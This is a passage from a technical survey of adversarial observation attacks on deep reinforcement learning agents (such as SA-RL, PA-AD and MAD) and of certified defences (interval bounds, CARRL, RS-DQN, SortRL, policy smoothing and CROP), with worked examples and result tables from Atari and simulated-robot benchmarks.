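Reinforcement learning does not always find the best solution, and Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the result. They trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each agent and reported the lowest return. Sun and colleagues later tested how much the settings matter by trying 216 combinations against one walking robot, whose return without an attack was about 4,470. Only one of the SA-RL attackers brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500.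 A random sample of 100 of these combinations would have had a 46% chance of including that one.

### A director and an actor

SA-RL becomes harder as observations grow, because the attacker has to learn a separate change for each input. A simple hopping robot has 11 inputs, while the usual stack of Atari frames has 28,224. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, splits the task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the agent's behaviour should change. An "actor", which does no learning, uses the agent's gradients to find an observation in the ball that produces this change.

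Against a DQN, the director names the action the agent should take next, and the actor tries to make the agent take it. In Pong the director chooses among six actions, however large the image is. For an agent that chooses at random, the director gives a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as "less up, more down", and the actor pushes them as far that way as the ball allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attack always pushes this far, so the director doesn't need to learn how far to push. If a small shift towards "down" hurts the agent, a larger one hurts it more. Against a robot, the director names a target motor command and the actor gets the agent as close to it as it can.

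The proof assumes that the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice Sun and colleagues used approximations, often a single FGSM step, and for agents with random actions they relaxed the problem in a way that may lose the guarantee. Unlike SA-RL, the attack also requires the agent's weights, but developers testing their own agent already have them.

In return, the director learns faster. The actor changes the agent's behaviour as much as it can from the start, so an untrained PA-AD attacker resembles MAD, whereas an untrained SA-RL attacker resembles random noise. About a fifth of the 216 PA-AD attackers reduced the walking robot's return below 2,000. At that rate, ten random tries would include at least one success about 90% of the time.

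The difference was largest in Atari. Sun and colleagues attacked a Pong agent with ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. They averaged each return over 1,000 games:

- with no attack, or with random noise: 21
- SA-RL: 20
- MAD: 15
- minimising the Q-value: 14
- making the best action less likely: −10
- the same with momentum, which improves the gradient search: −14
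- PA-AD: −21

SA-RL had as many training steps as PA-AD but had almost no effect. The attack that minimises the Q-value has a more sensible target than the older attack on the best action, but it did worse here, even with ten gradient steps to the older attack's one. This is probably because, in such a small ball, it is easier to push an agent away from one action than towards a particular other one. In another game, RoadRunner, the Q-value attack was the stronger of the two. The agent's return fell from 46,278 without an attack to 17,012 under the older attack, 5,765 under the Q-value attack and 0 under PA-AD.

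The Pong result is also the agent's worst-case return at this budget, because no score can be lower than −21. The attack also reached the lowest possible score in RoadRunner and Tutankham. In other games, PA-AD's lead was sometimes too small to mean much. In Seaquest, a DQN scored 2,304 points under PA-AD and 2,337 under the momentum attack, but scores varied by more than 800 points between episodes.

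Sun and colleagues offer an explanation for why such small perturbations fool these agents. They compared a Pong DQN with an image classifier of similar design, using 100 steps of PGD with ε = 0.005 to try to force each network to choose a randomly selected wrong output. The attack succeeded 15% of the time on the classifier and every time on the DQN. They attribute the difference to training, since a classifier learns to score the right answer well above the others, while a DQN learns to predict returns. If two actions lead to nearly the same return, the DQN's estimates for them should be close, so a small perturbation can reverse their order. One such reversal should reduce the return only slightly, but a planning attacker can combine many of them.

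### The same robots under successive attacks

The most direct comparison comes from four simulated robots that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2021 and Sun and colleagues later attacked at the same budgets. The robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant, all trained with PPO and without a defence. Both papers report identical returns for the attacks they share, so they very probably used the same agents. Each entry is an average over 50 episodes, followed by the standard deviation between episodes.

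| Attack | Networks trained for the attack, per agent | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3167 ± 542 | 4472 ± 635 | 7117 ± 98 | 5687 ± 758 |
| Random noise | none | 2101 ± 793 | 3007 ± 1200 | 5486 ± 1378 | 5261 ± 1005 |
| Guided by a critic, after Pattanaik and colleagues | none | 1464 ± 523 | 3424 ± 1295 | 5761 ± 119 | 4934 ± 1022 |
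| MAD | none | 1410 ± 655 | 2869 ± 1271 | 1836 ± 866 | 1759 ± 828 |
| Robust Sarsa | 30 value functions | 794 ± 238 | 1336 ± 654 | 489 ± 758 | 268 ± 227 |
| SA-RL | 100–200 attackers | 636 ± 9 | 1086 ± 516 | −660 ± 218 | −872 ± 436 |
| PA-AD | 50 attackers | 160 ± 136 | 804 ± 130 | −356 ± 307 | −2580 ± 872 |

The attack guided by a critic, a network that estimates returns, did no more damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and it left the Ant with 87% of its clean return. PA-AD put the upper limit on the Ant's worst-case return more than 7,500 points lower than the critic attack had, with the same agent weights and perturbation budget. Unlike Pong, the Ant task has no known minimum return that would confirm the worst case had been found, and a better attack could lower the limit again.

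Attackers did not always need the agent's weights to do well. Zhang and colleagues also tried Snooping, in which the attacker records 100 episodes, trains a network to imitate the agent and runs MAD on the imitation. The resulting observations reduced the agent's HalfCheetah return to 1,637, slightly below the 1,836 from running MAD on the agent itself.

PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the robots, but SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah. The table does not isolate the effect of the method, because each SA-RL result was picked from two to four times as many attackers. This makes PA-AD's three wins more impressive and may explain its one loss. Picking the lowest of many averages also tends to understate the return under attack. For SA-RL on Walker2d, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 73 points, so new episodes might give a somewhat higher return. This effect is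 smaller than most of the gaps in the table.

Each column describes a single trained agent, and the standard deviations don't measure how much return another agent would lose after the same training. To reduce the role of chance, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each robot, ranked them by their lowest return under random noise, the critic-guided attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and used the median agent. They did not include the newer, learned attackers in the ranking, so the chosen agent may not be typical under those attacks.

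The time it takes to train an attacker helps explain why researchers settled for a single agent. Sun and colleagues needed 1.92 hours on one GPU to train an SA-RL attacker for Walker2d, and 1.46 hours to train a PA-AD attacker. At those rates, training 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers takes roughly 190 to 380 hours per agent, and training 50 PA-AD attackers takes 73 hours.

SA-RL can miss the best attack even when observations are small. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, an observation has only two numbers. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL reduced a DQN's return to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45, close to the minimum of −200. Rewards in this task are sparse, so an attacker gets little feedback on most attempts. PA-AD has fewer possibilities to explore because it uses full pushes.

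### Attacks that change gradually or selectively

All the attacks in the table may change the perturbation completely from one step to the next. Real errors often persist: a GPS receiver that reads two metres too far north will probably still do so a moment later. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied *temporally coupled* attacks, which add a limit on how much the perturbation δ may change between steps:

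‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

Every coupled attack is also an ordinary attack inside the ball, so the best coupled attack cannot be stronger than the best ordinary one. A coupled attack may still defeat an agent that learned to withstand rapidly changing noise but never encountered a steady drift. The attacker has to keep track of its last perturbation and plan how to reach the next one. With ε̄ = 0.02, it needs ten steps to move the perturbation on one sensor reading from +0.1 to −0.1.

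Duan and colleagues (2025) returned to attacks that do not plan beyond the current step. Their attack, DAPGD, is a distribution-aware form of PGD that maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between the agent's action distributions with and without the attack. This distance measures how little two probability distributions overlap. When both distributions are bell curves with the same fixed spread, it is exactly a quarter of the divergence that MAD maximises, so both attacks have the same optimal observation. They can differ when the spread also depends on the observation, as it does with some training algorithms. DAPGD can then account for changes in the spread.

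STAR, also from 2025, combines a learned attacker with the older idea of attacking selectively. A learned mask concentrates the perturbation where it is most useful, and the training objective encourages the attacker to steer the agent into vulnerable states. The mask can reduce the total perturbation, which makes the attack harder to notice. But an attacker allowed the full budget at every step can also leave some observations alone, so STAR can lower the known upper limit only by finding attacks that earlier searches missed.

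## Certificates from bounding the network's outputs

Even a thorough attack can miss a harmful observation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of a handwritten eight. PGD searched the ball around the image with 200 steps and ten random restarts, but the classifier still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same ball that was classified as a two.

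A certificate does not need such a search, because a trained network is a known formula, so one can calculate bounds on its outputs that hold everywhere in the ball.

### Passing ranges through a network

These networks mostly alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

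*Interval bound propagation* replaces each number in this calculation with a range. If the agent observes an input of 1 and ε is 0.4, the range is 0.6 to 1.4. Gowal and colleagues describe the ranges by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

The absolute value is needed because a negative weight reverses a range without making it narrower. With weights of 2 and −3 and a half-width of 0.4 on both inputs, the output has a half-width of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. Applying a ReLU to both ends of a range turns −1 to 2 into 0 to 2. After the last layer, each action has a range that contains all the Q-values the network could give that action for inputs within the ball. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

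Interval bounds can be too wide because they don't track which numbers rise and fall together. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(s), another computes ReLU(s + 1), and the next layer subtracts the first from the second. For any s between 0.6 and 1.4, the result is 1. But the two units' ranges are 0.6 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.4, so interval bounds allow anything from 0.2 to 1.8. In a deep network, this excess can build up from layer to layer until the final ranges are too wide to be useful.

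*Linear bounds* keep track of how each number depends on the input. A ReLU whose input stays positive throughout the ball just passes the number on, and one whose input stays negative always gives zero. Only a ReLU whose input can have either sign causes difficulty. If its input lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above, a method called Fast-Lin encloses the function between two parallel lines:

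(u/(u − l)) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l)) · (z − l)

Combining these lines through all the layers gives a lower bound on each Q-value that is linear in the observation and holds throughout the ball. The minimum of a linear function over a ball is easy to calculate. In the example above, both units stay positive, so the difference is (s + 1) − s, and the linear bounds give exactly 1.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals in deep networks, but not always. If z lies between −0.5 and 2.5, the lower line falls to −0.42 at the left end, while the interval bound is correctly zero because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Computing the exact limits is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for a robot that has to decide several times a second.

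### CARRL and a choice between left and right

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such bounds to choose an agent's actions. Their method, CARRL, is added to an already trained DQN. The attacker can move the observation by at most ε, so the true state must lie within ε of what the agent sees. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all these possible states, then chooses the action with the highest lower bound.

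Take an invented agent that observes a single number s and has two actions, with

Q(left) = 7 · ReLU(s) and Q(right) = 5 + ReLU(s)

An agent observes s = 1. An ordinary DQN estimates a value of 7 for left and 6 for right, so it goes left. If an attacker can shift the observation by up to ε = 0.4, the true state could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. The value of left could then be as low as 4.2, while the value of right is at least 5.6, so CARRL goes right.

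If the observation was accurate, the cautious choice of going right scores 1 point less than going left. Going right scores 1.4 points more than going left if the true state is 0.6, but 3.4 points less if it is 1.4. CARRL compares only the lowest value of each action, so it doesn't account for how much better going left might have been.

In Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers added a certificate of how much the cautious choice can cost. It limits the difference between the best Q-value in the unknown true state and the Q-value of the action CARRL took:

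loss ≤ (highest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action)

In the example, this gives 9.8 − 5.6 = 4.2. The true maximum is 3.4, because left is worth 9.8 only when s is 1.4, and right is then worth 6.4. The certificate combines the best case for one action with the worst case for another, although the two cases cannot occur together.

Observations have units, and a robot may know its own speed precisely but another vehicle's position only roughly. Lütjens and colleagues therefore allow a separate εᵢ for each input. For the l-infinity norm, the lower bound for an action is

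c + Σ Aᵢsᵢ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

where the numbers c and Aᵢ come from combining the lines through the network. In the example, A is 7 and c is 0 for left, which gives 7 − 0.4 × 7 = 4.2.

### Why a proof can fail when the agent is safe

With separate interval bounds, left is worth at least 7 − 7ε and right at most 6 + ε, which proves that an attacker cannot change the ordinary agent's choice of left only when ε is below 0.125. The choice is actually safe for any ε below 1/6, or about 0.167, because left is better whenever 7s is greater than 5 + s, which means whenever s is above 5/6.

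At ε = 0.15, for example, the proof fails because the interval for left starts at 5.95 and the interval for right ends at 6.15, so they overlap. But left is worth 5.95 only at s = 0.85, where right is worth 5.85, and right is worth 6.15 only at s = 1.15, where left is worth 8.05. The agent is safe, but the method cannot prove it because the bounds are too wide, or *loose*.

Gowal and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting one output from the other before applying the ranges. The difference here is 6 · ReLU(s) − 5, which is at least 1 − 6ε, so the proof works for ε up to 1/6. Subtracting first gives an exact bound here because the network has only one hidden unit. In a larger network, it removes the looseness from the last layer but not the looseness that builds up in earlier layers.

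A network with a small certified radius may therefore simply be hard to analyse.

Loose bounds harm CARRL less because it only has to rank the actions correctly. Everett and colleagues compared its fast linear bounds with tighter ones from a linear-programming solver in their collision-avoidance task. For ε below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action in more than 99% of steps over 60 episodes. They diverged at larger ε. In one situation with a large ε, the lowest Q-value found by sampling was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16.

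### Avoiding collisions and balancing a pole

In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle moves at 1 metre per second towards a goal and picks one of 11 changes of direction at each step. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 if it does neither. Another agent crosses its path in a straight line and doesn't give way. The attacker may alter only that agent's observed position, and uses a single step of the fast gradient sign method to try to make the DQN choose the action with the lowest Q-value. Lütjens and colleagues also tested uniform random noise, and ran 500 episodes for each combination of attack and defence.

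Both attacks and noise caused the ordinary DQN to collide more often and earn less reward. Adding CARRL reduced collisions, and the benefit was greatest under the strongest perturbations, an attack of 0.23 metres and noise of about half a metre. On undisturbed observations, a modest ε reduced the reward only slightly.

A larger ε kept reducing collisions but eventually also reduced the reward. In the first paper the reward dropped sharply above an ε of about 0.1, and in the second above about 0.2. The vehicle then stayed so far from the other agent that it never reached its goal, which Lütjens and colleagues describe as running away. They say this is partly because a large ball contains situations unlike any the network saw in training, so its Q-values there are unreliable. Even with perfect Q-values, the vehicle might stop or flee if every action appeared to risk a collision.

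This weakens the guarantee in the hardest cases. To cover an attack of 0.23 metres, ε must be at least 0.23, and at that value the reward had already dropped. In one illustration, CARRL with ε = 0.1 avoids a collision despite noise of up to 0.4 metres. The certificate covers noise only up to 0.1 metres, so this success is an experimental result that the certificate doesn't guarantee.

Cartpole was an easier test, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step, up to 200. Everett and colleagues ran it from 200 random starts, with a network of two layers of four units, and let the attacker alter all four inputs. An attack of 0.075 reduced the DQN's return from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. In the 2019 experiment, uniform noise of up to 0.25 reduced the return from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it only to 180.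 Here too, a much larger ε made the agent worse under every attack and noise level.

In both tasks the attacker targeted the plain DQN, so the results are weak evidence about an adaptive attack, which could exploit CARRL's caution. In the example with two actions, suppose the true state is 1.6, where left is worth 11.2 and right 6.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can make the state appear as low as 1.2, and the ordinary agent still goes left. But CARRL, seeing 1.2, considers states down to 0.8, finds worst-case values of 5.6 for left and 5.8 for right, and goes right, losing 4.6 points in a state where the undefended agent was safe.

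### What CARRL certifies

CARRL certifies bounds on the Q-value that the network assigns to an action at one step, but it doesn't certify that this value is right. If training never included a wall on the right, the network may value moving right at 5.6 or more throughout the ball, and the agent could still crash even though the proof about the network is correct.

Everett and colleagues state that they assume training has made the network converge to the optimal Q-values. They add that if every learned value were within some α of the optimal one, one could widen all the bounds by α. This would not change which action CARRL chooses, since it lowers every lower bound equally. But there is no general way to find α for a trained DQN, and they call convergence a major open problem.

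Even perfect Q-values leave out the effect of later attacks, as in the example of the bridge and the road, so the agent's return under a continuing attack may be lower than the bound. CARRL therefore gives no certified lower bound on the return of an episode. Researchers later obtained such a bound by adding random noise to the observations.

If a sensor's errors are normally distributed, no finite ε covers all of them. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. But if the errors are independent, the chance that every reading stays within that limit over 20 steps is about 36%.

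### RS-DQN: a separate network for the policy

CARRL changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the network. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) instead presents RS-DQN, a method for Atari games that trains the network so that its choices are easier to certify. RS-DQN aims to prove action consistency, meaning that the agent picks the same action everywhere in the ball. Such a proof holds even if the Q-values are wrong, but it doesn't show that the action is good.

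Earlier work had found that training a Q-network directly on attacked observations severely damages its performance. Fischer and colleagues therefore use two networks. The first learns Q-values in the usual way, from unaltered observations. The second, called the student, learns to choose the action that the first rates highest, and only the student plays the game. Because the student only has to rank the right action first, robustness training can change it without disturbing the first network's estimates of future reward.

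To make the student's robustness provable, they pass the whole ball through it as intervals and penalise it if another action could score highest. Training starts with the ordinary imitation loss alone. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, the weight shifts gradually to the interval loss, while ε grows from 0 to 1/255, one brightness step. This schedule lets the student learn the game first. Gowal and colleagues found a similar schedule necessary for image classifiers, and showed that networks trained on interval bounds adapt until the bounds become tight.

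Fischer and colleagues then played 15 games and searched at each state for the largest ε at which the intervals still proved the action unchanged. The table gives the average radius in units of 1/255. All the scores were measured without an attack.

| Game | DQN score | RS-DQN score | RS-DQN average provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.028 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.373 |
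| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.075 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.383 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.233 |

For the ordinary DQN, the average certified radius was at most 0.001 in every game, which reflects both real weakness and loose bounds. The DQN is certainly vulnerable to changes of about one brightness step, since PGD at that budget cut its Pong score to −20.73, but its true radius could still be far larger than 0.001.

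Fischer and colleagues describe RS-DQN's scores as similar to the DQN's but slightly lower. That is fair for Freeway and Boxing, but RS-DQN scored 15 points lower in Pong and 45% lower in Road Runner. The Bank Heist difference may be chance, because the DQN's score had a standard deviation of 239 points between games, giving a standard error of about 62 over 15 games. The comparison also somewhat favours the DQN, because they used its best weights from training but the final weights of RS-DQN's student network.

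They are also wrong to read an average radius above 1 as proof that the agent keeps its action when every pixel changes by one brightness step. If half the states had a radius of 0.2 and the other half 2, the average would be 1.1, but the attacker might still change the action in the states with the smaller radius.

The same architecture scored higher in Pong with adversarial training, which uses PGD examples instead of intervals and gives no proof. That version averaged 15.87 under PGD at about the same budget, compared with 5.13 for the provable version under no attack. The gap shows how much training the student to be provable lowered its score.

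### SortRL: limiting how fast the outputs can change

Another approach is to build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly, so there is no need to calculate ranges. SortRL, introduced in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024), takes this approach. Its network is *1-Lipschitz* in the l-infinity norm, meaning that if no input changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε.

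A certificate then requires only the gap between the two highest action scores. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the runner-up's by at most ε, so it can close the gap by at most 2ε. The agent therefore keeps its action under every perturbation smaller than half the gap. With scores of 0.50 and 0.46, the certified radius is 0.02, slightly more than 5/255.

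The network gets this property from its units. Each unit adds a trainable constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and adds them up with fixed weights of 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. None of these operations can enlarge the biggest change in the inputs. The weighted sum cannot do so because its weights add up to no more than 1.

Half the gap often underestimates the true radius. Dividing both Q-values in the example by 7 makes them 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. At s = 1 the gap is then 1/7, which certifies a radius of 0.071, compared with 0.125 from separate intervals and a true radius of 0.167. The rule assumes that the best action's Q-value falls and the runner-up's rises, both as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows, but in this example both fall. SortRL relies on training to make the gaps large enough.

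Standard reinforcement learning doesn't work well on this network. The outputs of its layers drift upwards, and correcting the drift requires stable averages, which are hard to get while a learning agent keeps encountering new situations. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary agent first and record 100,000 Atari states with the actions it took. The new network learns to copy these actions, while a second loss widens the gap in states where the network agrees with the ordinary agent but the gap is still small.

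They motivate the method with Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss of return. The error in the bound's constant does not affect their argument, because they use only the case in which the attacker cannot change any action and the loss is zero.

The table below shows results on four Atari games. The attack is ten-step PGD. The last column gives the action certification rate at a budget of 1/255, which is the share of visited states in which the proof works.

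| Game | DQN, no attack | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, PGD at 5/255 | States certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| Road Runner | 43,390 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100.0% |
| Bank Heist | 1,325.5 | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 | 99.69% |

SortRL, unlike RS-DQN, kept nearly all of the ordinary agent's score. The two results are not directly comparable, because Fischer and colleagues started from much weaker DQNs, with 9,407 points in Road Runner rather than 43,390. Nie and colleagues list RS-DQN among their baselines, but the scores they quote are for its adversarially trained version, which has no certificate.

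If the proof works at every state of an undisturbed episode, an attacker within the budget cannot change any of the agent's actions, so the episode would go the same way under attack, given the same random events in the game. SortRL appears to achieve this in Pong at a budget of 1/255. In Bank Heist, about three in every 1,000 states remain unproven, and an attacker who changes the agent's action at one of them can lead it into states that nobody has checked.

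It is also unclear how Nie and colleagues count certified states for the video games. They place two ordinary linear layers on top of the sorting layers and, because ordinary layers can amplify a change, use interval bounds to keep them robust. But when they describe the count, they mention only the half-gap rule, which isn't sufficient by itself for a network with ordinary layers.

At budgets above 1/255, the evidence comes only from attacks. In Freeway, SortRL scored 27.2 at 20/255, compared with 21.2 for the best competitor. In Jumper, a platform game with randomly generated levels, it scored 9.10 on the training levels both without an attack and at 40/255, where every pixel may change by 16% of the full brightness range. The unchanged score may reflect real robustness, but it may also mean that PGD failed. Nie and colleagues mention that taking a maximum makes their network hard to train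 by following gradients, and this could also hinder PGD, which follows gradients too. They did not test the network against learned attackers.

### How far these methods scale

Computing time is not the main obstacle. In the collision task, CARRL took 1.85 milliseconds to choose an action on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.30 for the plain DQN, and the time for linear bounds grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. But Everett and colleagues applied these bounds only to small networks, with two layers of 64 units for the vehicle, and with only two uncertain inputs.

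The CARRL experiments included Pong, but did not use linear bounds there. The attacker moved the ball down in the image by up to seven pixels. The defence was given the direction, so it moved the ball back up by each possible whole number of pixels, ran the DQN on every version and chose the action with the best worst-case value. This recovered much of the lost score over 50 games per setting. The method works because there are at most a handful of images to check, whereas a general perturbation set around an Atari screen contains far too many.

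Interval bounds can handle much larger networks, but the guarantees become weak. Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and proved its answer correct for only about 6% of them under perturbations of up to 1/255. On handwritten digits, which are far simpler, they proved about 92% correct under perturbations of up to 0.3. Atari screens seem to lie between these extremes. Fischer and colleagues obtained proofs for stacks of four frames, with a large loss of performance in some games, while Nie and colleagues used single frames and lost little performance.

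All three methods also require a short list of actions to compare. CARRL needs a lower bound for each action, and the other two need a best action and a runner-up. A robot controller that sets the force of each motor has a continuous range of actions, and even a tiny perturbation will usually change its output slightly. Everett and colleagues left extending CARRL to such controllers as an open problem.

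## Certificates from adding random noise

Calculated bounds on a network's outputs get looser with each layer, and they do not limit how far the return of a whole episode can fall. Adding random noise to the agent's observations avoids both problems. Researchers measure how well the noisy agent performs without an attack, then derive a certificate from those measurements and the known distribution of the noise. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights or size, and it covers agents with continuous actions.

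### Why noise limits an attacker

*Randomized smoothing* comes from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and the most frequent label becomes the output. An attacker who changes the picture by an l2 distance of ε shifts the distribution of noisy copies by ε. If ε is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions largely overlap, so the classifier's answers cannot differ much between them.

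The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows how much the answers can change. Suppose the classifier answers "eight" on 95% of the noisy copies. The classifier that would lose most from the attack is one that answers "eight" whenever the noise along the direction of the attack stays below a threshold. To get 95% without an attack, the threshold must be 1.645σ above the centre. If the attacker moves the cloud by σ towards it, only 0.645σ of room remains, and 74% of a bell curve lies below that point. In general, an answer with probability p keeps a probability of at least

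Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Every other classifier with the same p loses at most this much.

### Attackers who react

This proof does not carry over directly to an agent. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows why with a two-step episode. After the first step, the attacker sees the agent's action, which can reveal something about the noise in the first observation. The attacker might then raise the second observation if that noise was positive and lower it if the noise was negative. The proof for classifiers requires the pair of noisy observations to form a shifted copy of the original cloud, but here one half of the cloud has moved up and the other half down.

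Kumar and colleagues certify the result of the whole episode and let individual actions change. They do this because certifying each action separately gives no useful bound on the return if the proof fails at a single step, even when the choice of action at that step hardly matters.

In their method, *policy smoothing*, the agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on that one noisy version. The attacker has an l2 budget ε for the whole episode. If δₜ is the change at step t, then

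√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ ε

The attacker may use everything that has happened so far, including the noise at earlier steps, but must choose each change before the agent draws that step's noise.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the classifier's formula still holds. If the smoothed agent reaches a target return with probability p without an attack, it does so under any such attack with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). With p = 0.95 and ε = σ = 0.2, this lower bound is again about 0.74.

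### The idea of the proof

The proof replaces an attacker who reacts with one who doesn't, without making the worst case any milder. It starts with attackers who choose randomly. At least one outcome of their random choices is as bad for the agent as the average, so a deterministic attacker can do just as much harm.

The next part works backwards from the end of the episode. Say an attacker has a budget of 0.5 left for the last two steps, and uses 0.3 on the first and 0.4 on the second (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). The attacker can choose the direction of the second change after seeing how the agent reacted to the first, but the noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the size of the change affects the worst-case probability. The attacker fixes the 0.3 before it sees the first step's noise, so the 0.4 is also fixed by then.

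Replacing the two changes with a single change of 0.5 at the earlier step therefore leaves the worst-case probability the same. Repeating this for each earlier step produces an attacker who uses the entire budget on one number in the first observation. With no budget left, the attacker cannot react to what happens later, so the calculation for classifiers applies.

The argument compares the worst possible games for each attacker, so it does not show that altering the first frame is the best way to attack a Pong agent. In an actual game, a later attack may do far more harm. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The agent earns the reward only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. A better bound would therefore need some knowledge of the game or the agent.

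### How large a budget the guarantee covers

A total l2 budget of 0.2, spread evenly over 200 steps, allows a change of only 0.2/√200, or about 0.014, at each step. On an image, the attacker would have to divide that change among thousands of pixels.

The usual Atari attacks need a much larger budget. Kumar and colleagues used frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so changing every pixel in a frame by one brightness step, 1/255, gives an l2 distance of 84/255, or 0.33. Doing this to 100 frames, roughly the length of a single rally in Pong, takes a total l2 budget of 3.3.

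The number of test episodes also limits the certificate. The true p is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence. Even if the agent succeeded in all 10,000, they could conclude only that p is at least 0.9997. The guaranteed probability then falls to one half at a budget of 3.43σ. A million successful episodes would raise that limit only to about 4.5σ.

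Policy smoothing is far from covering the standard attack. To guarantee better than even odds of winning one rally against changes of 1/255 throughout, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.96, nearly the whole range from black to white, and the agent would have to win every test rally despite that noise.

### From a probability to an expected return

The theorem bounds the probability of one event at a time. To bound the expected return, one applies it to every possible score and adds up the results. In Cartpole, for example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each of up to 200 steps, so the expected return is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each step. If, for illustration, each probability were 0.95, the clean return would be 190, and an attacker with a budget equal to σ could not reduce it below 148. Kumar and colleagues estimated each probability with 99.975% confidence,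 so that all 200 estimates hold together with 95% confidence.

They tested the method on Cartpole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car. For comparison, they attacked undefended agents, which had no added noise, using PGD on the Q-values. The attack used its budget only on steps where a wrong action would lower the Q-value by more than a set threshold. In Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified lower bound on the smoothed agent's return was higher than the undefended agent's return under this attack.

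This comparison is unusually strong because a lower limit for one agent exceeds an upper limit for the other. Apart from a small chance of statistical error, no future attack with the same budget can reverse the ranking.

The method failed on a full 21-point game of Pong. The bound allows for a game in which one early change ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each rally is almost a fresh start. If an attacker needs a budget of 1 to win one rally, it needs about √21, or 4.6, to win 21 rallies. The theorem cannot take this into account, so its bound has to cover the possibility that a budget of 1 is enough to win all 21.

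The true worst case is therefore probably well above the bound in such games. Kumar and colleagues also tried to attack the smoothed agents, averaging the Q-values over 128 noise samples to guide the search. The agents did much better than the certificate guaranteed, which may be because the certificate was loose or because the attack was weak. Attacks on smoothed agents are hard to design well because the attacker can plan only for average noise, while the agent acts on a single draw.

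The Atari agents act on the last four frames, and the results cover an attacker who may alter each frame only once, when it first appears. Many attack experiments instead let the attacker choose new changes for all four frames at every step. The games also repeat the agent's previous action at random moments. Kumar and colleagues point out that without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning series of actions and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to any observation attack.

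### CROP's certificate for single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) presented three noise-based certificates in *CROP*, all for an attacker with an l2 budget at each step. The first concerns action consistency. At every step the agent makes 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, averages each action's Q-value over them and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the Q-values change gradually with the observation, so a large enough gap between the two highest averages guarantees that a small change to the observation cannot change the chosen action.

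Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

With q₁ = 0.60 and q₂ = 0.50, the certified radius is 0.127σ. But these averages are estimates, and with 10,000 samples at the 95% confidence level used by Wu and colleagues, each could be off by up to 0.012. Allowing for this error reduces the radius to 0.096σ. If the gap between the averages is smaller than 0.024, there is no certificate. This is a problem for a DQN, because two actions are often almost equally good and should have almost the same value.

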